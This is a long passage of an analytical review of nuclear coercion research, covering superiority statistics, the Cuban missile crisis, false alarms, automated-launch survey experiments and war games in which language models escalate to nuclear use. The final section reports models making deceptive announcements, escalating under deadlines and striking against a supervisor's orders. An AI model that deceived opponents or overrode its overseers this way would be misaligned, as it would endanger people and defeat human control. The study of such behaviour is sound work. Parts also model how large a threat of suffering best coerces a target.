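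Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He studied 20 crises between nuclear powers, involving 26 pairs of opponents, and counted each pair twice, once from each side. The state with more warheads was more likely to win. Kroenig reasoned from brinkmanship theory that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and could therefore run a greater risk of one.

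Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) repeated Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* and found the result much less certain. Kroenig had reported that, if superiority made no difference, a link this strong between superiority and victory would appear by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time. His calculation had mistakenly sorted the 26 pairs into 17 groups. Correcting that raised the figure to 3.9 percent, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit for statistical significance. A secure second-strike capability predicted victory more consistently than a larger arsenal did, as the classic theory implies. But Higgins and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

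Sukin and Abby Fanlo's *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) examines how large a nuclear lead has to be before it matters. According to Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), the superior side does better if superiority means having at least one more warhead, but the advantage disappears if it means having at least twice as many. When one side had at least 18 times as many warheads, the weaker side deterred it 82 percent of the time.

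Sukin's explanation is that a hopelessly outgunned state gives in before a crisis begins unless its survival is at stake. The states that do enter a crisis are therefore desperate and will accept more risk than their opponents. Similarly, the targets that defied an actor with overwhelming power to cause suffering would tend to be those with the most to lose by yielding.

### Why the studies disagree

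Kroenig examined which side achieved its goals in a standard list of international crises, while Sechser and Fuhrmann examined whether demands worked without force. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of the entries on the standard list contain no coercive threat. The list records an American victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964 because American aircraft carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages and the Soviets complained. Many studies also count the Gulf War of 1991 as an American victory, although Iraq had rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that every dataset has limitations and that scholars have long accepted this one.

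Neither side's statistics isolate threats to use nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) re-examined the cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. They found such a threat, open or implied, in only 6 of the 50 pairs they count as having a nuclear-armed threatener. In a wider search, they found ten nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change of conduct.

| Year | Threatener | Target | Demand | Success? |
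|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
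| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No |

Classifying even this short list of cases takes some judgment. The targets did what was asked in 1956 and 1973, but very likely for other reasons. In October 1969 President Nixon put nuclear forces on alert to make Moscow press North Vietnam to settle, but he didn't make clear what the alert was for, so the Soviets could hardly have complied. Downes and Glaser don't claim that the threat was the only cause in the cases they record as successes. With three successes in ten cases, a different verdict on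 one case would change the success rate from 30 percent to 20 or 40 percent.

According to one account, the more common of two routes to a nuclear threat is a dispute that escalates step by step, with either side able to drop out along the way. The states that stay in are about equally determined, so their arsenals no longer predict who will win, and the outcome depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. In June 1969 Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China still refused to talk. In August Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites, and China agreed to talk.

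The other route is surprise. Japan hadn't taken atomic bombs into account when it went to war, so it had to reconsider its whole position after Hiroshima. Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage in the power to hurt to matter most in such cases. The first threat of mass suffering made with a new technology might well come as a surprise too. 1945 would then be a closer parallel than Berlin or Suez, although Japan was already losing the war and a later target might not be.

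### Attacks that never happened

Deterrence is harder to study than compellence because nothing happens when it works. Suppose states make deterrent threats in 100 disputes and the targets attack in 5. The threats may have prevented 50 attacks or none, depending on how many targets would have attacked otherwise. Eleven of the twenty important cases that Downes and Glaser left out of their list were deterrent nuclear threats, and checking whether the target complied is not enough to score them.

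Researchers can instead compare how often different pairs of states fight. Robert Rauchhaus did this in 2009 and reported an enormous deterrent effect. Bell and Miller (2013) found that a computational error had inflated his estimate by a factor of several million. Using what they considered a sounder method, they found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than two states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states also have other reasons not to fight each other, since most are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous too. Bell and Miller say that nuclear weapons may still prevent particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

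They also found little support for the stability-instability paradox, in which security at the nuclear level encourages smaller wars. They did find that nuclear states started more low-level conflicts with states that had no nuclear weapons, mostly new opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* found that this result relied heavily on two features of their method, one of which was including every pair of states in the world. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. When they added it to the data, pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. This fits the paradox better, since indirect fighting is one way to keep a war small.

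Individual cases don't settle the matter either. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang argued that the tests had emboldened Pakistan for a time. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues the opposite from the same events.

Successful coercion might also be invisible if weaker states make concessions before anyone threatens them. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happens often with nuclear weapons. They argue that a target would give up something important only if it expected a nuclear threat, that observers would notice so large a concession, and that the target could usually wait safely to see whether the threat came. The last reason may not hold if the threatener is bound by a program that carries out the punishment without further warning.

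The standard data on threats and crises end in 2001 and 2010. There is no recorded case of one actor with advanced AI trying to deter another by threatening mass suffering, so we would have to guess how to adjust even a perfect estimate from these data.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The records of October 1962 show much of what leaders were thinking on the brink of nuclear war, which statistics can't show. After American planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade. The American nuclear arsenal was about eight times as large as the Soviet one. On October 24, American strategic forces went to their second-highest alert level, and Soviet ships carrying more weapons turned back.

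Kennedy's first moves fit the theory of brinkmanship well. Several advisers wanted to bomb the missiles in Cuba at once, but he chose a blockade. It hurt the Soviet Union much less than bombing would have, but it created a risk that something would go wrong and left the next move to Khrushchev. Kennedy later told an aide that he had put the odds of war between one in three and even.

On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers took it for a deliberate escalation. They had agreed days earlier to bomb the responsible missile site if this happened, but Kennedy held back. The same day, another American plane strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and the American fighters that came to escort it home carried nuclear missiles.

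That evening Kennedy's brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. In public Kennedy offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles. Both leaders thus gained something, and Downes and Glaser count the crisis as a partial success for each.

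In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to lower the risk of war once they saw how little they controlled, whereas in a simple contest of nerve each would have raised it until one quit. This supports Schelling's view that fear of losing control puts pressure on governments. It fits less well with the idea that the more resolute side wins by accepting more risk, because Kennedy made a concession too. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba and was preparing to use them, so the outcome doesn't show that its larger nuclear arsenal mattered.

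Some of the worst dangers had no influence on American decisions because American leaders didn't know about them. The Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, and Washington didn't learn of the warheads until decades later. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

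These hidden risks gave nobody any leverage, and they left Kennedy weighing an invasion while underestimating the chance that it would turn nuclear.

### False alarms

On October 5, 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The warning system rated it as almost certainly real. Officers at the air defense headquarters in Colorado had doubts, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the United Nations. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, and its designers hadn't set it to ignore echoes from so far away.

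On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Relations were tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before. Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

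Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched if he had reported the warning as genuine. But he and the American officers in 1960 all correctly concluded that no attack was under way by asking whether one made sense, even though their instruments indicated one.

They were right to give the background so much weight. Suppose real attacks come once in a thousand years, and a warning system detects every one but also raises a false alarm every ten years. Then only about 1 alarm in 101 is real. In a crisis that makes an attack a hundred times more likely, the same alarm has an even chance of being real. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous during the confrontations in which a threatener most wants its threat to look automatic.

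### The Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, which gave them a reason to launch as soon as their instruments showed an attack. The Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to remove that reason.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later said it had several safeguards. The leaders would switch it on during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for loss of contact with the leadership and for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil from instruments that measured light, radiation and ground shaking. If all three conditions held, the crew could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

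Accounts differ on how much of this could happen without people. According to Yarynich, the designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so Perimeter as he described it was not quite Kahn's doomsday machine. Because it was secret, it also couldn't deter American leaders. Its main use was to let Soviet leaders wait instead of reacting to a doubtful satellite signal.

A threatener in the strait could likewise wait for several independent kinds of proof that the fleet had sailed. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile, but this threatener could stop the punishment if it discovered a mistake, unless it had given up control to make its threat believable. But if the victims were digital minds on fast computers, they might suffer a great deal before anyone noticed the mistake.

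The larger H is, the more reliable such a system must be. Suppose serious false alarms occur once every ten years and people catch 99 percent of them. The chance of a mistaken punishment is then 0.1 percent a year, or about 5 percent over fifty years. If H is 100, mistakes cause an expected harm of 0.1 a year. If H is 10,000, they cause 10 a year, which is as much as the whole strait is worth to the target in the earlier examples. To bring this back to 0.1, people would have to catch 99.99 percent of false alarms.

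The nuclear record can't show that anyone has achieved that. If ten serious alarms each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, there would still be about a 35 percent chance that all ten ended harmlessly. The alarms of 1960 and 1983 ended safely, but they could have done so even if the safeguards were much too weak for a threat of this size.

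## Survey experiments: how people judge and answer catastrophic threats

Survey experiments can address questions that history can't answer, such as whether Khrushchev would have acted differently if a computer had controlled the American missiles. Researchers describe the same crisis to two groups of people, change one detail for one group and compare the answers. The main experiments concern nuclear weapons, so they apply to threats of suffering only by analogy.

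### A nuclear threat controlled by a computer

Schelling's theory of commitment implies that a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this idea in Britain. In the scenario, Russia under Vladimir Putin invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. Putin announces that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

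In one version of the scenario, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, a direct measure of p, and said whether they would support crossing it.

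The first experiment, in September 2023, split 800 British citizens about evenly between the two versions. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. This is what commitment theory predicts. Even so, 42 to 47 percent of respondents supported crossing the line, depending on the version.

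Schwartz and Horowitz thought the wording might have exaggerated the difference, since a real automated system might let people override it. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens and left out the sentences about who or what would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was small enough to be due to chance.

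In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), gives their average answers, including those to a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
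| Chance of accidental nuclear use if it doesn't | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Reluctance to cross the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The MPs found the two nuclear threats equally credible, at about 39 percent, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer controlled the weapons. Although that difference is only about ten people in a group this size, it was statistically significant.

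Putin's wording affected responses at least as much as the computer did. In the first experiment with the public, 54 percent supported crossing the line after the vague warning, compared with 45 percent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

### The fear of an accident

In the automated version, the citizens in the first experiment also rated Russia over 13 points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. This probability is q in the compliance rule, (p − q) × H > b, and automation raised it slightly more than it raised p. Under the rule, these respondents therefore had no extra reason to back down, but they still became more reluctant to cross the line.

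Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident could make a target give in. That fear would give NATO a reason to comply if doing so ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off, but not if the system would stay on whatever NATO did.

The MPs' answers are even harder to fit to the rule. On average, they thought that staying behind the line would reduce the chance of nuclear use by 12.2 points if Putin was in control and by 10.9 points if a computer was. By the rule, they should have been slightly less willing to comply with the automated threat. (The 1.3-point difference is too small to mean much, but it certainly doesn't explain why they were more willing.)

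### Why the politicians backed down

One explanation from Schwartz and Horowitz is that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is better to make the limited sacrifices of believing in God than to risk eternal damnation.

Suppose an MP is confident that the chance of nuclear use is 39 percent if Putin decides. If a computer decides, she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent. The average is 39 percent in both cases, so she should make the same choice under the compliance rule. An MP who gives extra weight to the worse possibility would back down only when facing the computer. Pascal's wager doesn't quite explain this, because someone trying to avoid an unlimited loss should also yield to a 39 percent chance of it from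 Putin. To explain the difference, we have to assume that she dislikes uncertainty itself, which the standard deterrence models leave out.

Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down if the threat came from an unprecedented machine. This fits existing theory. In Powell's formula for resolve, if winning is worth 10 and disaster is worth −100, raising the value of backing down from −20 to −10 reduces a state's resolve from 27 to 18 percent. A threat that gives the target's leaders an excuse to yield can therefore work better without becoming more credible. The MPs answered only a few questions, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

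Showing the MPs both versions may also have affected the result. A minister in a real crisis would face only one threat, while the MPs could compare two and might have felt that the difference ought to matter. They might also have tried to answer consistently, which would have hidden part of any real effect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that such experiments usually give much the same results as those that show each person only one version.

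A more serious limitation is that the respondents knew the system was on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article about the findings, accepts that a government would be very unlikely to share the program's code and would have a reason to bluff. If a target saw only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, and otherwise expected a human to decide, the 12.3-point gain in credibility would shrink to about 3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found "meaningful but modest". The respondents also had nothing to lose by standing firm.

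They had also expected the automated threat to provoke a backlash, such as more support for military spending, but found no significant difference from an ordinary nuclear threat. Attitudes toward Russia may already have been too hostile to get much worse. Still, without a larger backlash, a government may have one less reason to keep people in control.

### Whether people would carry out a nuclear threat

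The simplest deterrence models assume that a threatener will back down once its threat has failed. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) asked 103 British MPs, 420 American officials and 406 British officials what they would do after such a failure. The officials were government employees in policy roles, not senior advisers. Participants imagined that they were their country's national security adviser. In the scenario, Iran had used chemical weapons despite their leader's public threat of a devastating nuclear response, killing about 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 local civilians.

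The leader could attack Iranian military sites with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike had a better chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause more damage to the surrounding area. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed one.

In another scenario, India's prime minister had warned of nuclear retaliation, and Pakistan then dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian barracks. Participants judged whether he would want to retaliate with nuclear weapons. As before, they had first read that a large majority of his public was either for or against it. The table shows how many thought each response likely.

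| | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran: public against | Public in favor | Expect India's leader to prefer nuclear retaliation: public against | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American officials | 34% | 57% | 61% | 82% |
| British officials | 26% | 42% | 58% | 83% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% | 64% | 77% |

Many participants would thus have carried out the threat against Iran, even with a conventional alternative. This supports Zagare and Kilgour's view that some threateners would rather retaliate than back down, so their threats need no commitment device. Iran had no nuclear weapons in this scenario, so the result doesn't contradict the argument that retaliation is suicidal in a nuclear standoff.

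The results also suggest that public opinion can make a threat more credible. India's rivals could read the polls and raise their estimate of p, much as they would if India had committed itself in some other way. Public opinion significantly affected the MPs' expectations of India, but its effect on their own advice about Iran fell just short of statistical significance.

Public opinion mattered less in a third scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Support for nuclear retaliation was 9 to 11 points higher when the public favored it, but the difference was significant only among the British officials. Participants may therefore have thought foreign leaders follow public opinion more than they themselves would. Smetana and colleagues leave open whether public opinion would strengthen a dictator's threats.

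### Who supports a strike on civilians

Several studies of ordinary Americans use a scenario by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which the United States is winning a costly ground war against Iran and could end it quickly by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56 percent of respondents in Sagan and Valentino's 2017 study would have killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American troops. About 48 percent would have killed 2 million.

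In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 American adults whether to continue a ground war or launch a nuclear strike, and varied the number of troops at risk. When the scenario didn't mention troop deaths, about one in seven chose the strike. When it put 40,000 troops at risk, 50 percent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 36 percent chose one that would kill 2 million. On average, about 70 percent of respondents preferred to continue the ground war.

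People who believed more strongly in punishment were also more likely to support a nuclear strike. The survey included eight statements and questions on topics such as the death penalty, abortion and whether "some people deserve to suffer". Those who gave a punitive answer to at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who gave one or none. Republicans were much more supportive than Democrats overall, but most of the difference disappeared among equally punitive people.

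A leader known to be this punitive might raise both p and q, as a threatener with a reputation for cruelty might. The survey can't show how many leaders think this way, and some respondents may have given tougher answers than they would act on in office.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Later in the survey, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues let everyone choose between the ground war and both nuclear strikes. Among those whose only nuclear option had at first been the larger strike, which would kill 2 million, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. Nearly all of those supporters now chose the smaller strike, including 169 people who had at first preferred the ground war, one of whom called it "kind of like a bargain".

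Among those who had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one hardly changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. So the results don't fit a simple rule that a worse alternative makes any strike look better. Seeing both strikes together also made 59 people across the two groups stop supporting nuclear use.

The increase after people saw the smaller strike agrees with Powell's finding that limited options can make a nuclear exchange more likely. In the survey, both strikes would have saved the same number of troops, and respondents found the smaller one acceptable because it would have killed fewer people. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) call this the better bomb effect in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*.

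The political scientist Sharon Weiner gave people a list of nuclear strikes to choose from, with or without an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American reports that more people refrained when the list included that option. Some of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths, although they could presumably have refused to choose any. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente add in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that when the list lacked that option, most people chose some form of retaliation.

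This is a problem for the formal models, which assume that a player considers every available action. A leader given only a page of strikes might never seriously consider doing nothing. The true chance of punishment would then depend partly on how an adviser laid out the page, which the target can't see. Weiner thinks the option not to launch should be as prominent as the others.

### Why a larger threat may not feel larger

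When people considered one strike at a time, raising the number of dead from 100,000 to 2 million reduced average support by only four points. The psychologist Paul Slovic attributes this partly to psychic numbing, in which each additional victim adds less to our concern, and total concern may sometimes even fall as the number rises. Slovic (2023) contrasts psychic numbing with the singularity effect, our strong concern for a single individual.

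Psychic numbing weakens the argument that a larger threat makes up for low credibility. Suppose the target feels only the square root of the threatened suffering, so that 100 units feel like 10 and 10,000 feel like 100. Threatening a hundred times as much suffering then raises H only tenfold. If the larger threat is also one-twentieth as credible, p × H falls by half. Without numbing, it would have risen fivefold. If concern stopped growing altogether, a larger threat would deter no better, even if it were equally credible.

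Numbing also makes threats more dangerous for the victims, because it weakens the target's reaction to a threat without reducing the suffering if the threat is carried out. In the earlier illustration with many targets, expected suffering was lowest, at about 0.7 units per target, when the threat was 63 units. Numbed targets would feel that threat as about 8. Around 46 percent would defy it, instead of 1.2 percent, and expected suffering would rise to about 29. To get the same compliance as before, the threatener would have to threaten almost 4,000 units, and expected suffering would be about 47.

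The surveys support only part of this argument, because their respondents decided whether to inflict harm on foreigners, not whether to give in to a threat against people they wanted to protect. Numbing in the threatener has a different effect. It reduces any reluctance to carry out a very large threat, so p falls more slowly as the threat grows. If both sides are numb, a larger threat could deter more or less than a smaller one. The respondents also weren't completely numb. With 40,000 troops at risk, support for the strike that would kill 2 million was 14 points lower than for the smaller strike, and few people chose the larger strike when they saw both together.

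A threatener might therefore gain more by making the suffering vivid than by adding victims. Smetana and colleagues cite an experiment by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells in which vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast made people less willing to use nuclear weapons. A target might react similarly to the suffering of a few people it could see, in which case the threatener could coerce it by threatening far fewer people. The square-root example wouldn't apply to an AI system that added up suffering exactly. Such a system would take a very large threat more seriously than the people it worked for would.

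AI could also make human judgment worse. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* describes safeguards they had proposed earlier, including a rule that someone besides the president must agree to any use of nuclear weapons. Such a rule would make a threat a little less credible. If two people each had an independent 90 percent chance of approving retaliation, there would be an 81 percent chance that both would approve it. A government that wanted its threats to look certain would be tempted to remove both people from the decision, as Putin did in the Estonian scenario.

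## Simulated crises played by AI models

Researchers have had language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, play the leaders in simulated crises. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The games are direct evidence of how some AI systems make and respond to threats, but the threats are nuclear, so the results apply to threats of prolonged suffering only by analogy.

The first studies of AI models in simulated crises are from 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found considerable agreement but also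 significant differences. A 2025 study of 12 later models, summarized in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), found similar escalation, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led fictional states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with far more nuclear weapons and the other with a much larger army.

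On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available options, adapted from Kahn's ladder of escalation, ranged from complete surrender to a full-scale nuclear attack.

The player that chose the more aggressive option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A player won immediately if its lead became large enough; otherwise, the player ahead at the end won. Once a player reached the nuclear options, each of its moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised the move by one to three steps. Only that player knew the increase was unintended.

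The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level. (A game against itself counts twice, once for each side.)

| | Nuclear signaling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signaling includes putting nuclear forces on alert. Tactical use means firing nuclear weapons at military targets. A strategic threat is a threat to destroy cities unless the other side surrenders, which is the closest thing in the game to a threat of mass suffering. In one game over mineral deposits, Gemini threatened to launch everything it had at the other side's population centers.

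Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser nuclear move into full-scale war.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules gave players little reason to concede, because the side that chose the milder option lost ground and got nothing in return. Several scenarios also included warnings that players who backed down would lose their allies or their standing in the world.

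### The 95 percent figure

Many news reports said that the models had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave the count as 20 games out of 21. Payne gives the 95 percent figure for tactical use in one passage. In another, he gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signaling, and adds that tactical use was less common. Both figures can be right, because in one game, GPT-5.2 against itself, neither side went beyond signaling.

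The figure for tactical use is probably a little too high, because it counts every move ranked at or above the first battlefield strike, including two that are only strategic threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

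Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave a figure of about 75 percent, close to the share of players that crossed the tactical threshold (32 out of 42). Whichever figure is right, players used nuclear weapons in most of these games.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, known to the players, although half of these games ended well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and crossed the threshold in all of them. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its games against other models, compared with two of six with a deadline.

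In one game, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win all the mineral rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated these into a full-scale war.

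A calculating player would also become more dangerous near a deadline. The last turn of Payne's game is the most dangerous because a nuclear strike then gains territory and nobody can retaliate, so a losing player risks nothing by escalating. In the earlier example of suffering inflicted day by day, a known final day instead made the threat fail, because punishing on that day gained the threatener nothing.

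The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In one scenario, the instructions told both players that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched its deliberate full-scale attack on the fourth turn of that scenario. In another, defeat meant the end of the player's government and the execution or imprisonment of its leaders. A fair test would compare the same scenario with and without a deadline.

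### Whether the threats worked

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after 18 percent of moves at or above the tactical threshold. A separate count of 28 such moves found de-escalation after four of them (14 percent). Opponents de-escalated after 77 (27 percent) of the models' 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

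These figures understate how well the threats deterred, because a threat can deter an opponent without making it de-escalate. If one side says "advance any further and I will strike", an opponent that stays where it is has complied. Payne counts this as a failure, just as if the opponent had escalated. Suppose that after 100 such threats, 27 opponents de-escalate, 40 stay at the same level and 33 escalate. By Payne's measure the threats worked 27 percent of the time, but up to 67 percent may have deterred the opponent.

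There is also no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of threats, which would suggest that threats helped if the rate on turns without one was 10 percent, but that they made matters worse if it was 40 percent.

Credibility had little effect on the immediate response. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the explicit threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and usually followed its warnings with tougher action. Under the compliance rule, Claude's threats should have worked much better, because its opponents had reason to assign them a higher p. Opponents de-escalated after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's, but Claude's figure represents only ten of 34 threats, too few to rule out a real difference. The other models did learn to discount GPT-5.2's warnings, and Payne thinks this encouraged them to attack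 it.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Its announcements were more deceptive at middle levels, where it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Opponents could see this in the record of recent moves but didn't adjust to it.

Payne also argues, from three games in which a model played itself, that a crisis can escalate faster when each side finds the other's threats credible. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but played all 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. High mutual credibility therefore did not consistently go with faster escalation. A simpler explanation for the difference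 between the first two games is that Claude is more aggressive than GPT-5.2 when there is no deadline.

### Asking the same question five times

A much larger test in August 2026 used single questions instead of whole games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real country made the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

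In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and almost all of these recommended a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

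Only the order of the options changed between runs, yet all five runs gave the same answer on just 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

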